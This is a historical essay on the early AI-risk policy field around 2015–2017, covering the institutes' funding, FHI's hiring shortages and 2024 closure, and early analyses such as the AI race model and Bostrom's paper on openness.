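Bowerman, who did much of this work, wrote a frank account of the results. Over about a year, the team proposed hundreds of policy options on subjects from poverty to extinction and held more than a dozen meetings with British politicians, advisers and civil servants. The officials set aside the vast majority of the proposals without further study. Some would have cost the government money, such as more research on global catastrophic risks. Others would have hurt it politically, such as more disaster shelters, which seemed "too weird".

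One idea that passed the first round of selection was a parliamentary committee inquiry into unprecedented technological risks. The government must reply in writing to a committee's report, so an inquiry might have forced ministers to take a position. But such committees do no original research and mostly combine what their witnesses tell them. Witnesses on existential risk would have disagreed, and even FHI's researchers disagreed on key questions about what to do.

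Bowerman explained the failure with a model of how policy develops. People first gather information and identify a problem. Next they look for responses, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and then for policies that would produce those responses, such as a cap-and-trade scheme. They need to build a coalition of supporters at each step. He placed British climate policy near the end of this sequence and AI risk near the start, where people were still working out what the problem was. He also found it easier than expected to get meetings with policymakers. If he was right, work on AI risk policy in Britain was held back more by a lack of proposals worth presenting than by a lack of access to officials.

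The team had some success with general warnings. Senior civil servants read the 2014 brief, and the government's chief scientific adviser included a chapter by two of the brief's authors, *Managing existential risk from emerging technology* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), in his annual report. In 2016 the Centre for Effective Altruism merged the Global Priorities Project with most of its other teams. A report on existential risk and diplomacy, which Finland's foreign ministry supported, still came out under the project's name in early 2017.

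CSER contributed to the brief through Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also worked at FHI. The philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees were among those who founded the centre in 2012. In September 2013 it consisted of a board and one employee, who was applying for grants to hire more, according to notes by Open Philanthropy (2013). Its first postdoctoral researcher started only in autumn 2015, so the centre had almost no research staff when its name appeared beside the open letter that January.

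In September 2015 CSER helped hold an event on AI at Policy Exchange, a London think tank. At the event, Michael Osborne, the Oxford researcher who had spoken at Puerto Rico, suggested that automation could make a third of existing British jobs obsolete, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Exchange* (2015). CSER's staff later did more work on AI strategy, including a 2019 workshop at FHI, led by Shahar Avin, that produced *Intelligence Rising*, a game about how competition over AI might unfold.

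GCRI was smaller still, with Baum as its only full-time employee in March 2015. He and Tony Barrett had founded it in 2011 after meeting at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. It had no office and no money to hire, and relied on part-time staff and on academics whose day jobs overlapped with its work. Baum thought "research isn't worth much unless the ideas actually go places," and he was proudest of GCRI's contacts with officials and diplomats, especially on nuclear weapons.

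Baum recommended getting to know the people who make a decision, learning what they want and can do, and fitting risk reduction into that. He found that the best measures often differ from those that follow logically from the first analysis. For AI, this meant talking to researchers and their funders. GCRI had done little of this by 2015, and its FLI grant that July paid for analysis of paths to superintelligence. By 2021, AI dominated its research, thanks to money from one donor, Gordon Irlam. All nine new publications in GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) are about AI.

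### The institutes that did other work

MIRI had more money than most of the others, but it was a mathematics institute. Malo (2016), in *2015 in review*, reports contributions of $1,584,109, up 28% from 2014. MIRI hired four researchers during the year, while one of its three existing researchers, Nate Soares, moved into management.

Much of MIRI's work concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about consequences of one's knowledge that one has not had time to work out. For example, if a program will print a single number and nobody has run it yet, a careful reasoner should give "it prints 3" and "it prints 7" probabilities that add up to no more than 1, since they cannot both be true. The reasoner should also learn from patterns, such as by coming to expect 3 and 8 equally often among the digits of π without a proof. In 2015 MIRI found one method that met the first requirement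 and another that met the second, but the two seemed incompatible. MIRI hoped that such results would help people build advanced AI whose reasoning they could trust, but the results gave governments nothing to act on.

The closest MIRI came to policy work was two historical case studies by Katja Grace. One covered the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering experiments, and the other covered the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. MIRI also supported Grace's forecasting project, AI Impacts, which published 31 articles in 2015. Donors had earmarked $80,480 for it, about 5% of MIRI's contributions. MIRI added a research programme on machine learning in 2016 and made policy and public communication its priority in 2024.

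The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $2.9 million in 2015, more than any of the others, but 89% of that went to the winners of its grant competition. Nearly everyone at FLI worked for free, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Richard Mallah, one of its busiest volunteers, took part in nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops while working full-time at a software company.

FLI published open letters calling for action or research but did not write much policy analysis. After the Puerto Rico letter, it worked with Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, on a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 20,000 people signed it by the end of the year, including over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers. A third letter, from economists and business leaders, was about AI's effect on the economy. Letters like these show officials that a concern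 has support, but someone still has to define the weapons, compare a ban with weaker rules and work out how to check compliance. FLI had funded Heather Roff and others to do some of that work.

In early 2016 FLI began to depend less on volunteers. Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 for general costs and noted that FLI by then had two communications staff, who would cost about $150,000 a year. Open Philanthropy doubted that the articles FLI had published so far would do much to improve press coverage of AI. FLI now has more than 35 full-time staff.

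Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and his wife Mary endowed in 2014, had the longest time horizon of the institutes active in 2015 but had produced the least. Open Philanthropy's August 2015 report quotes the study's aim of anticipating how AI's effects "will ripple through every aspect of how people work, live and play", a scope far broader than catastrophic risk. The study planned to gather a new panel of experts every few years.

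The first panel, 17 people under Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, reported in September 2016 on how AI might affect transport, health care, policing, employment and other parts of daily life in a typical North American city by 2030. It recommended that governments at all levels acquire technical expertise in AI, but it found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The panel was looking only 14 years ahead, which made that finding easier to reach. Bostrom and Open Philanthropy also thought the greatest dangers were probably further off, so the panel contradicted them less than it might seem to.

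### The Strategic AI Research Centre

With FLI's largest grant, FHI and CSER set out to create a centre devoted to policy for advanced AI, which none of the seven had been. The Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* summarises their plan. The Strategic AI Research Centre would develop policies for governments, industry leaders and others to enact, and would analyse and test them before anyone built the technology. It would focus on the long term, when AI systems come to exceed human abilities in most fields.

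The plan warned that policy has often lagged behind powerful technologies, and that with nuclear fission this delay created a risk of catastrophe. Safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place, so work on them had to begin well before the technology was feasible. The 2014 brief noted that the bombing of Hiroshima came only six years after Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt.

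Fission is a good argument for starting early, but a weaker one for thinking that early policies can be specific. In 1939 physicists already knew that a bomb would need uranium, so an official who took them seriously could have proposed controls on uranium immediately. In 2015 nobody knew whether superintelligence would have an essential ingredient scarce enough to control, or what that ingredient would be. The 2014 brief warned that, for this reason, the new technologies might be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons.

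The grant was only about £1 million over three years, but the University of Oxford announced that it would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. Cecilia Tilli of FHI said that growing interest in the field was allowing policy analysts to take part "for the first time".

Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists three papers and two workshops that the centre had produced by the following autumn. Bostrom wrote about the strategic effects of openness in AI development, and Toby Ord drafted a study of lessons from the development of the atomic bomb. The third was a technical paper on how to interrupt a learning system safely. The workshops covered the control problem and policies for responsible development. The centre's researchers were also working on arms races, warning shots and information hazards, which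 are risks from spreading true information. Ord's study did not appear among the publications of the Centre for the Governance of AI until 2022.

This research was useful, but it was far from policy that a government could enact. Meanwhile, two researchers, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, were setting up a group on the global politics of AI, and the centre's work developed into FHI's Governance of AI Program in 2017. In 2018 Jade Leung, a researcher in the programme, said in Kumar's profile that it did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term", which she blamed on the degree of uncertainty about the problem. Three years after the grant, the team was still mostly deciding which questions to ask, much as Bowerman's model would have predicted.

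### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave the University of Cambridge £10 million for a ten-year centre. Price was to direct it, with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Three other universities joined, with the work led by Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) explains that CSER and a Cambridge humanities centre developed the proposal, but that the new centre would be separate from both.

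Its remit was wider than CSER's. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, wrote that safe and beneficial AI in the long term would be at the centre's core, but that it would also study autonomous weapons, different kinds of intelligence and the opportunities AI might bring. Philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists who doubted that superintelligence was coming therefore had a reason to take part, but only some of the £10 million would go to the questions that concerned FHI and CSER.

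The length of the grant probably mattered more than its size, since £1 million a year is not much for four universities. FLI's awards lasted three years at most, and a young researcher who took one had no guarantee of a job afterwards. Ó hÉigeartaigh saw ten years of funding as a big step towards letting talented people make a lasting career in the field. He expected about ten postdoctoral posts, most likely starting in April 2017. So although the centre opened in 2016, the most generous funding announced in 2015 probably paid for little research in its first sixteen months.

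### The closure of FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) grew by a third in 2016, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. Its staff peaked at around 40 shortly before the pandemic. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, though much of the second grant remained unspent. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, had little administrative capacity for hiring and in 2020 froze recruitment and fundraising. The AI governance team, by then FHI's largest, left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

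Sandberg blames the closure on a clash between a fast, informal institute and a slow faculty with rigid rules. After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, FHI's staff still had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend it. He also faults FHI for putting too little effort into university politics, misjudging how its messages would sound to colleagues, and keeping an informal structure after it had grown too large for one. Sandberg admits that his history is not unbiased. In a statement quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), the university called the closure a difficult decision and praised FHI's contribution, but gave no reason.

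Oxford gave FHI academic standing that GCRI lacked, but the faculty controlled whom FHI could employ. Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to arrange senior posts for people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. This seriously handicapped FHI, which wanted to advise governments on AI and needed lawyers, political scientists and computer scientists as well as philosophers.

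## Why so few people could write policy analysis on advanced AI

### The vacancies of December 2015

At the end of 2015 FHI had money to hire several new researchers. It advertised four posts, three of them at the Strategic AI Research Centre, with a deadline of 6 January. *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the job descriptions on FLI's website.

The AI policy fellow had to be able to assess the social, economic and strategic effects of future technologies, identify the main risks and analyse policy options. FHI suggested a background in economics, political science, another social science or risk analysis. The AI strategy fellow would study technologies that were possible in theory but not yet fully developed, judge how plausible they were, and work out how they might affect the development of AI. FHI wanted "outstanding analytical ability" for this post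 and did not specify a discipline. Neither description mentions law or experience in government.

When FHI circulated the advertisements online, a reader asked whether the institute was short of people or money. FHI replied that it was "way more talent constrained rather than funding constrained". British institutes working on existential risk had raised about $10 million from outside the effective altruism movement, and recruitment was now their biggest bottleneck.

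The reader who asked was still reluctant to apply, because FHI seemed to want only people with doctorates and expected too many applicants to reply to each one. Another reader pointed out that MIRI employed researchers without graduate degrees. FHI replied that it did too, and changed the wording to say that candidates should "normally" have a PhD. FHI therefore expected enough applicants, but too few it would want to hire.

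That month 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation within effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good), published *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks*, a review of research careers in AI risk. Its staff had spoken to leading academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies. The review reported that some organisations, particularly those with strong academic ties, found it harder to identify researchers they wanted than to raise funds. It called this a recent development that could reverse.

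Not every organisation had enough money. GCRI had none to hire anyone, and the Global Priorities Project was still trying to fill a gap in its 2016 budget. The shortage of people was worst at the institutes that had just won large grants, probably because the money had arrived faster than anyone could train researchers. Higher salaries would not have helped much in the short run, since the skills take years to acquire.

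The Future of Humanity Institute gave the policy post to Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University. He was to find out whether formal models and simulations could help compare AI policies, and to organise a workshop at which people with a stake in AI would test policies against different possible futures. Both projects were attempts to predict a policy's effects, which FLI's call for proposals had asked policy centres to do and nobody knew how to do. The technical post went to Jan Leike, who moved to DeepMind before the end of 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute does not mention an AI strategy fellow in its account of that year's hiring, so the strategy post may have stayed empty.

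### How many people there were

Nobody kept a register of the field. The available counts come from people inside it, and they measure different things.

| Date | Count | What it covers | How it was reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 or early January 2016 | 12 people | Full-time researchers on existential risk from AI, technical or not | Andrew Critch listed everyone he knew of |
| End of 2016 | 11 people | Research members of FHI's group on the global politics of AI | FHI's own figure |
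| 2017, edited later | 9 organisations | Places doing serious work on long-term AI policy | Brundage's knowledge of the field |
| Around 2018 and after | About 30 people | The leading researchers in AI policy and strategy | 80,000 Hours' estimate, with no stated method |

Critch, a researcher at MIRI, made his count to persuade people to apply to FHI. He named all twelve in *AI strategy and policy research positions at FHI (deadline Jan 6)* and asked readers to tell him whom he had missed. Six of them worked at MIRI, mostly on mathematics, so very few of the twelve were likely to write about policy. He left out Katja Grace and Seth Baum, who had both won FLI grants that July for forecasting and risk analysis. He also left out people who worked on the subject only part-time. He estimated that fewer than 30 AI researchers spent at least a fifth of their research time on safety, and that fewer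 than 30 other people worked full-time on existential risk in general.

Brundage called his 2017 list of places "nearly comprehensive", but the guide has changed since and its list does not reflect 2015 well. The list starts with the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was still part of FHI in 2017. CSER, GCRI, DeepMind and Google Brain, a deep learning group at Google, all existed throughout 2015. OpenAI was founded at the end of that year, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre opened in 2016. The other two entries, AI programmes at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and at Harvard's Belfer Center, date from about 2017.

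Even the organisations that existed in 2015 had few jobs. CSER had only just hired its first postdoctoral researcher, and DeepMind was advertising for a policy researcher as late as June 2017. At the end of 2015, anyone who wanted to be paid to write about policy on advanced AI probably had to work at FHI.

In a career profile that it was still updating in December 2021, 80,000 Hours wrote that until recently it had been very hard to enter the field as a researcher without quickly becoming one of its top 30 or so people. That figure describes a researcher's rank more than the size of the field. The profile estimated that there were perhaps 20 to 50 full-time technical safety researchers and said that only "a handful" of people worked on strategy or long-term policy. Together, the counts support a figure between a few people and a few dozen for most of the period, depending on whether one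 includes part-time researchers and volunteers.

### What kept the number low

The work called for an unusual mix of knowledge. Brundage advised newcomers to become familiar with many disciplines and expert in at least one. His list included AI, political science, law, economics, philosophy and national security, and he thought national security was especially short of people. He suggested reading about three AI papers a week until they could hold a conversation with AI researchers at a conference, even if they couldn't write a paper themselves. Anyone who wanted to put policies into practice also needed to know which officials mattered and which ideas were politically possible. People mostly learn this by working in or near a government or a company.

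Few people have all the necessary expertise, but a team can. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), Brundage said that policy researchers needed no particular level of technical understanding. Someone with no technical background could, for example, read the literature on surveillance and coercion and work out what AI might do for an authoritarian state. He expected much of the best work to come from technical and policy people collaborating. But an institute that could pay for only one policy fellow had to look for someone who could do a bit of everything.

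Career risk was another deterrent. 80,000 Hours warned that the wider academic world did not yet respect research on AI risk or have much contact with it. A young political scientist who spent two years on superintelligence might therefore finish with papers that no political science hiring committee valued. Contracts were also short, and an AI safety post that FHI advertised in the spring of 2015 was for two years. Brundage recalled that around 2014 some graduate students had stayed out of technical AI safety because they doubted there would be jobs in it, although the jobs did come. 80,000 Hours thought that people who left the field would have good alternatives, especially at technology companies, though this probably reassured programmers more than philosophers.

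There was also hardly anyone to learn from. Nick Beckstead, co-author of the chapter for the British government's chief scientist, was working at Open Philanthropy by 2017 and answered questions for Brundage's guide. When the guide's editors asked him for three people who might supervise a doctorate in AI policy, he named only Allan Dafoe. He said a student could also take a doctorate at Oxford and try to work with FHI, even without a supervisor who knew the subject. Brundage's colleagues at FHI had followed a similar route, and were taking or about to start degrees in machine learning, cybersecurity and zoology.

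University rules made the lack of a suitable degree a bigger obstacle. Brundage said that FHI would have liked to hire on demonstrated skill alone, but that universities often tie roles and pay grades to particular degrees. Applicants therefore needed a doctorate in another subject, because nobody offered one in advanced AI policy.

Much of the existing analysis was also out of reach. Brundage told Wiblin that some of it existed only in Google Docs that researchers shared among themselves. Wiblin suggested this was because people did not want to publicise their views yet and academic publishing is slow. Researchers may also have feared doing harm. Brundage's guide warns that stressing the strategic advantage of advanced AI, without also stressing cooperation, could help start an arms race. Outsiders could not correct or build on documents they had never heard of. They had to get to know the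 insiders first, which is why so much of Brundage's advice is about networking.

AI policy had no textbook, whereas technical AI safety at least had *Superintelligence* as a shared starting point. Brundage recommended Dafoe's long reading list on the global politics of AI and hoped his own guide would help. For practical experience, he suggested existing programs such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science fellowships, which place scientists in Congress and federal agencies. These programs taught people how government works, but nothing about advanced AI. Fellowships designed for the field came later. Even now, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of hiring documents, finds the supply of policy and governance staff less robust than that of young technical researchers.

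Critch blamed modesty. He thought nearly everyone with the right qualifications assumed someone else would do the job better, so almost nobody applied. He wrote that those already in the field were "the people who stepped up", not the most talented people humanity had to offer. The reader who hesitated over FHI's advertisement fits Critch's explanation fairly well. Still, modesty would have been less of an obstacle if there had been a degree or a junior post in which people could find out whether they were good enough.

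### Flynn's account of the bottleneck

By 2017, institutes were complaining that they could not find people, yet Wiblin often met very able people who wanted to work on AI policy and could find few places to apply. Carrick Flynn tried to explain how both could be true. He had joined FHI about two years earlier as an office manager on a three-week contract, had become its main recruiter, and was now managing its AI strategy programme. He was later founding assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*.

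Flynn argued in September 2017 that the field lacked people skilled in what he called disentanglement research. EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* quotes his definition of it as work on a subject where "the core concepts, questions, and methodologies are under-defined". The researcher turns a large, vague problem into questions that other people can study. Flynn's model for this kind of researcher was Bostrom.

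Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Flynn's draft, gave an example. Advanced AI might arrive gradually, through a fast takeoff of the kind Bostrom described, or through something in between. People who argued about these possibilities used terms such as "recursive self-improvement" so loosely that they had trouble explaining their disagreements to one another. With a clear classification of scenarios, an analyst could say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. An economist or a lawyer could then study the policy without first settling what the future would look like.

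Flynn concluded from this that the work had to happen in sequence. Disentanglement produces questions that ordinary experts can answer. Their answers show which strategy is best, the strategy leads to specific policies, and many people can then work on getting governments and companies to adopt them. If very few people can do the first step, everyone else has to wait. Flynn therefore told most of his readers, including extremely talented ones, that they would find it hard to contribute directly for now. He advised them to build skills and influence and, with a few exceptions, not to push specific proposals yet. He did want certain specialists immediately, such as experts on Chinese politics, international relations and forecasting, and he thought a shortage of managers and administrators made everything worse. FHI alone had four such jobs to fill.

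FHI needed researchers who could set their own direction, because it had no well-defined questions to give to anyone else and too few managers to supervise them. It could therefore turn away good people and still be short of staff. This explanation also fits the Strategic AI Research Centre's first years, when the team was mostly deciding which questions to ask.

Flynn's account is weakest on the skill itself. He thought of it as an aptitude, like an ear for languages, that was not closely tied to other talents. He had tried it and failed. He did not know what made people good at it and could suggest no way to identify them except by their past success. One reader complained of searching the FHI and MIRI websites for the word "disentanglement" without finding it, and asked for three examples and a list of open questions. Replies cited good analytic philosophy, Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear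 strategy and the economist Ronald Coase. These examples are impressive, but they give a graduate student little guidance on how to do similar work.

Flynn found good disentanglement easy to recognise once someone had done it, so another reader suggested that Bostrom could set a vague question, invite anyone to answer it in a page or two, and mark the results. Most answers would fail within a paragraph or two, but the few that did not would justify the effort. Flynn had instead told people that they probably lacked the gift and then asked them to test themselves at their own expense. Beckstead was more encouraging. He thought that a smart, self-directed person could plausibly make progress alone because the field was so undeveloped, and he suggested trying for 50 to 500 hours. But 500 hours is about three months of full-time work, which is practical mainly for people with savings or a grant.

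Some readers of Flynn's draft doubted that disentanglement was so central. They disagreed with him about how many well-defined questions were already available and how much the answers would help. Their doubts had some merit. *A Call for More Policy Analysis*, a forum post from about the same time, lists questions that range from hopelessly broad, such as "Is an arms race scenario likely?", to fairly definite. For example, it raises the possibility that a breakthrough at a leading laboratory would show up in its electricity use or its company's share price. An energy analyst or a financial economist could have started studying that straight away.

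Another critic, who had experience in medicine, argued that if ten clever effective altruists wrote down every hypothesis they could think of about how the medical establishment works, they would produce nonsense that anyone with years in the profession could refute in minutes. AI strategy depends on how governments, companies and universities behave, and these are at least as complicated as hospitals. If the critic was right, the field needed people who had worked inside such institutions more than it needed people who were good at clarifying concepts. Bowerman's case supports this, since an experienced civil servant might have foreseen why British officials would reject most of his team's proposals.

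The objection defeats only part of Flynn's argument. Insiders know how a ministry works today, but they cannot infer from that whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or suddenly, and the best policy may depend on which it is. The field needed knowledge of both government and how AI might develop, and its institutes had far more of the latter. Flynn later marked the article as one he no longer endorsed.

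### A small pool or a narrow search

One reader of Flynn's article wondered why the field was trying to turn effective altruists into AI strategists when it could ask existing experts, most of whom keep office hours. The reader proposed forming several small teams, each with a machine learning researcher, an investor, a game theorist, a historian and someone from policy, to see whether they reached the same conclusions.

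FHI's own search in 2015 stayed fairly close to its existing circles. Besides the university's recruitment site, the advertisements appeared on FLI's website, on an effective altruism forum and on Practical Ethics, a blog run by Oxford philosophers. Sandberg (2015), in *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI*, sent them to a mailing list for transhumanists, who favour using technology to enhance human beings, in the hope of getting "some list-members into our office". Most of the readers these advertisements reached already knew about existential risk, and few were likely to be lawyers or civil servants, though FHI may well have advertised in other places that left less trace.

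The headcounts have a similar bias. Critch counted people by the risk they studied, so a professor who had spent ten years on liability for autonomous machines did not appear. Brundage knew that many people in AI policy had a background in law, and he told job-seekers to look at groups such as the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington. But he left these groups off his list of places for long-term work because most of their scholars studied AI that was already in use.

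FLI's grant competition came closest to testing whether a wider search would have found more people, since it was open to lawyers and economists as well as computer scientists. Few of the awards went to policy or strategy, and Open Philanthropy was lukewarm about those. This suggests that few people could write a strong proposal at short notice. But most applicants could propose work in law or economics without thinking about advanced AI, so the competition provides little evidence of how many lawyers or political scientists could have learned the subject if someone had paid them to spend a year on it.

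FHI's advertisement for technical researchers encouraged people with a strong background in machine learning or mathematics to apply even if they had never worked on AI safety, as long as they were willing to switch. Its policy advertisement did not require any knowledge of AI, but it did not explicitly encourage newcomers to apply. Brundage had worked on energy policy in Washington before he turned to AI, but by the time FHI hired him he had already published a long review of Bostrom's book. The group on the global politics of AI that Flynn and Dafoe set up in 2016 attracted more than thirty volunteers within the year, in addition to its eleven research members.

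## What the first policy analyses argued

By 2017 the few people able to write about policy for advanced AI had produced a handful of substantial works. Researchers at FHI wrote a mathematical model of a race to build AI, a paper on whether developers should share their research, and a set of criteria for judging policies on superintelligence, and a lawyer in private practice outlined a law.

### A race in which safety costs speed

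In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom urged AI projects to collaborate. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already studied what might happen if projects competed. They assumed that the first advanced AI would be so powerful that every team would badly want to build it first, and asked how much safety the teams would give up to do so.

In their model, *n* teams compete. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and some maximum *μ* equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a team that is 0.2 behind a rival in capability can match the rival's score by choosing a safety level 0.2 lower. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a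 disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

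The easiest case to work through has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the rival must choose a safety level just below *s* − *D*, and its expected payoff is then just below *s* − *D* too. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

$$s - D \le s(1-e), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s \le \frac{D}{e}.$$

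The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 0.8. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the probability of disaster falls to 0.6. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution. The rival does not win in any of these cases, but in the first two the leader takes fewer precautions because the rival might cut corners.

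Armstrong and colleagues expected enmity to make things worse. They were more surprised to find that information usually does too. They compared three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for a few example values:

| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
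|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance helps because a team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every situation. If it cuts safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Beating an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and the added risk in those cases creates an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). When capability matters enough, the team has no reason to cut safety at all.

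A team that knows its own capability can choose to cut safety only when it is weak. The winner then takes large risks only if every other team is weak too, which becomes rare as *μ* grows. When everyone knows all the capabilities, a strong leader also takes risks whenever a rival is close behind, and close finishes are much more common than races in which everyone is weak. In the third row of the table, however, where enmity is low and capability counts for little, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

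Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case of complete ignorance, because teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If so, the danger would tend to grow as teams learned how capable they were, even if nobody became more hostile or reckless.

The paper's advice follows from its model. Researchers should favour approaches to AI in which taking risks brings little advantage. Rival groups should build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge. In some situations they should keep their capabilities secret, although this makes it harder to build the trust an agreement requires. The paper does not explain how to get competing companies or countries to do any of this.

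The results depend heavily on a few assumptions. One is that the winner takes everything. If a team that came second still had a product to sell, it would have less to gain from cutting corners. Another is that safety always slows a team down, but in practice an unsafe system may also be too unreliable for anyone to want to use. Both assumptions make the race look more dangerous than it may be. On the other hand, every team in the model knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Real teams could easily underestimate the risk, which would make the race more dangerous than it is in the model.

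Brundage told Wiblin in 2017 that the paper presented a stark version of an arms race and that there were reasons for more optimism. He pointed out that developers would be easier to persuade to cooperate if safety measures required little sacrifice. Nobody had measured *e* or *μ* for a real company, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which changes would help, such as a longer lead, less enmity or precautions that slow development less.

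### Whether developers should share their work

Armstrong and colleagues recommended sharing discoveries to reduce enmity. Bostrom warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which circulated in 2016 and was published in 2017, that sharing could also make the race closer. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing algorithms and scientific ideas freely and releasing source code as soon as practical. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already did much of this, and OpenAI was named for the idea.

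Bostrom thought openness was mostly good in the short run. Any number of people can use the same software at little extra cost, so releasing it for free spreads its benefits. He expected further openness to have a small effect because so much was already public.

Over a longer period, companies might invest less in new research if rivals could copy the results immediately. Bostrom gave several reasons why they would still invest. Doing its own research helps a company understand other people's, and gives it a head start while rivals work out how to copy its idea. The best young researchers also prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputations. Bostrom could not tell whether a general rule requiring openness would speed AI up or slow it down. But he thought that if a single developer were somewhat more open about basic research, it would probably speed progress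 and do some good on balance.

His long-run analysis starts from two problems. The control problem is how to design very capable AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such systems to use them for the common good. Openness could make the control problem harder by removing the leading developer's room for manoeuvre. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front.

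Bostrom imagined an AI that works but needs another six months of effort to make it safe. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still finish first, but one with only a month's lead would be overtaken by someone less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. If enough competitors are close to the lead, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

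The racing model makes the disagreement about sharing more precise, because the leader's safety depends on the ratio of its lead to enmity, *D*/*e*. If openness cuts a lead of 0.2 to 0.1 and leaves enmity at 1, the probability of disaster rises from 0.8 to 0.9. But if sharing also halves enmity, the ratio stays the same and so does the risk. Openness therefore increases the risk only if it reduces leads by a larger proportion than it reduces enmity, and neither paper had evidence on whether it does.

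Bostrom also expected openness to speed up AI progress, though only modestly. Whether faster progress is good depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths, an earlier arrival would matter a great deal to people alive now. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a permanent disaster, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Safety research would probably be fairly open anyway, so a general move towards openness would speed it up less than it would other AI research. Even on this view, faster progress has one advantage, because superintelligence might arrive in time to prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war.

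The best argument for openness, made by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. Bostrom agreed that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he saw problems with having many competing developers. Some future technology might make attack much easier than defence, for example by letting anyone engineer a microbe that devastates the environment. The more people who could use such a technology, the harder it would be to stop all of them.

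He also doubted that AI systems would keep one another in check if there were many of them. Systems built from shared code could all have the same flaw, and a balance of power between AIs would not necessarily protect people. He noted that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques and being open about an organisation's goals were plausibly good, whether one prioritises people alive now or gives future generations equal weight. He also favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He had doubts about openness on source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities. Developers could act on this distinction, but it is hard to apply when one paper both improves a system and makes it easier to control.

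The argument is weakest on what the leader would do with its lead. Bostrom showed that a longer lead makes it possible to pause, but a company with investors and a year's advantage may prefer to extend that advantage. If leaders rarely pause for safety, secrecy brings little benefit to make up for the lost benefits of openness. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that the AI safety community disagreed about openness, and she thought people were right to fear a concentration of power over advanced AI.

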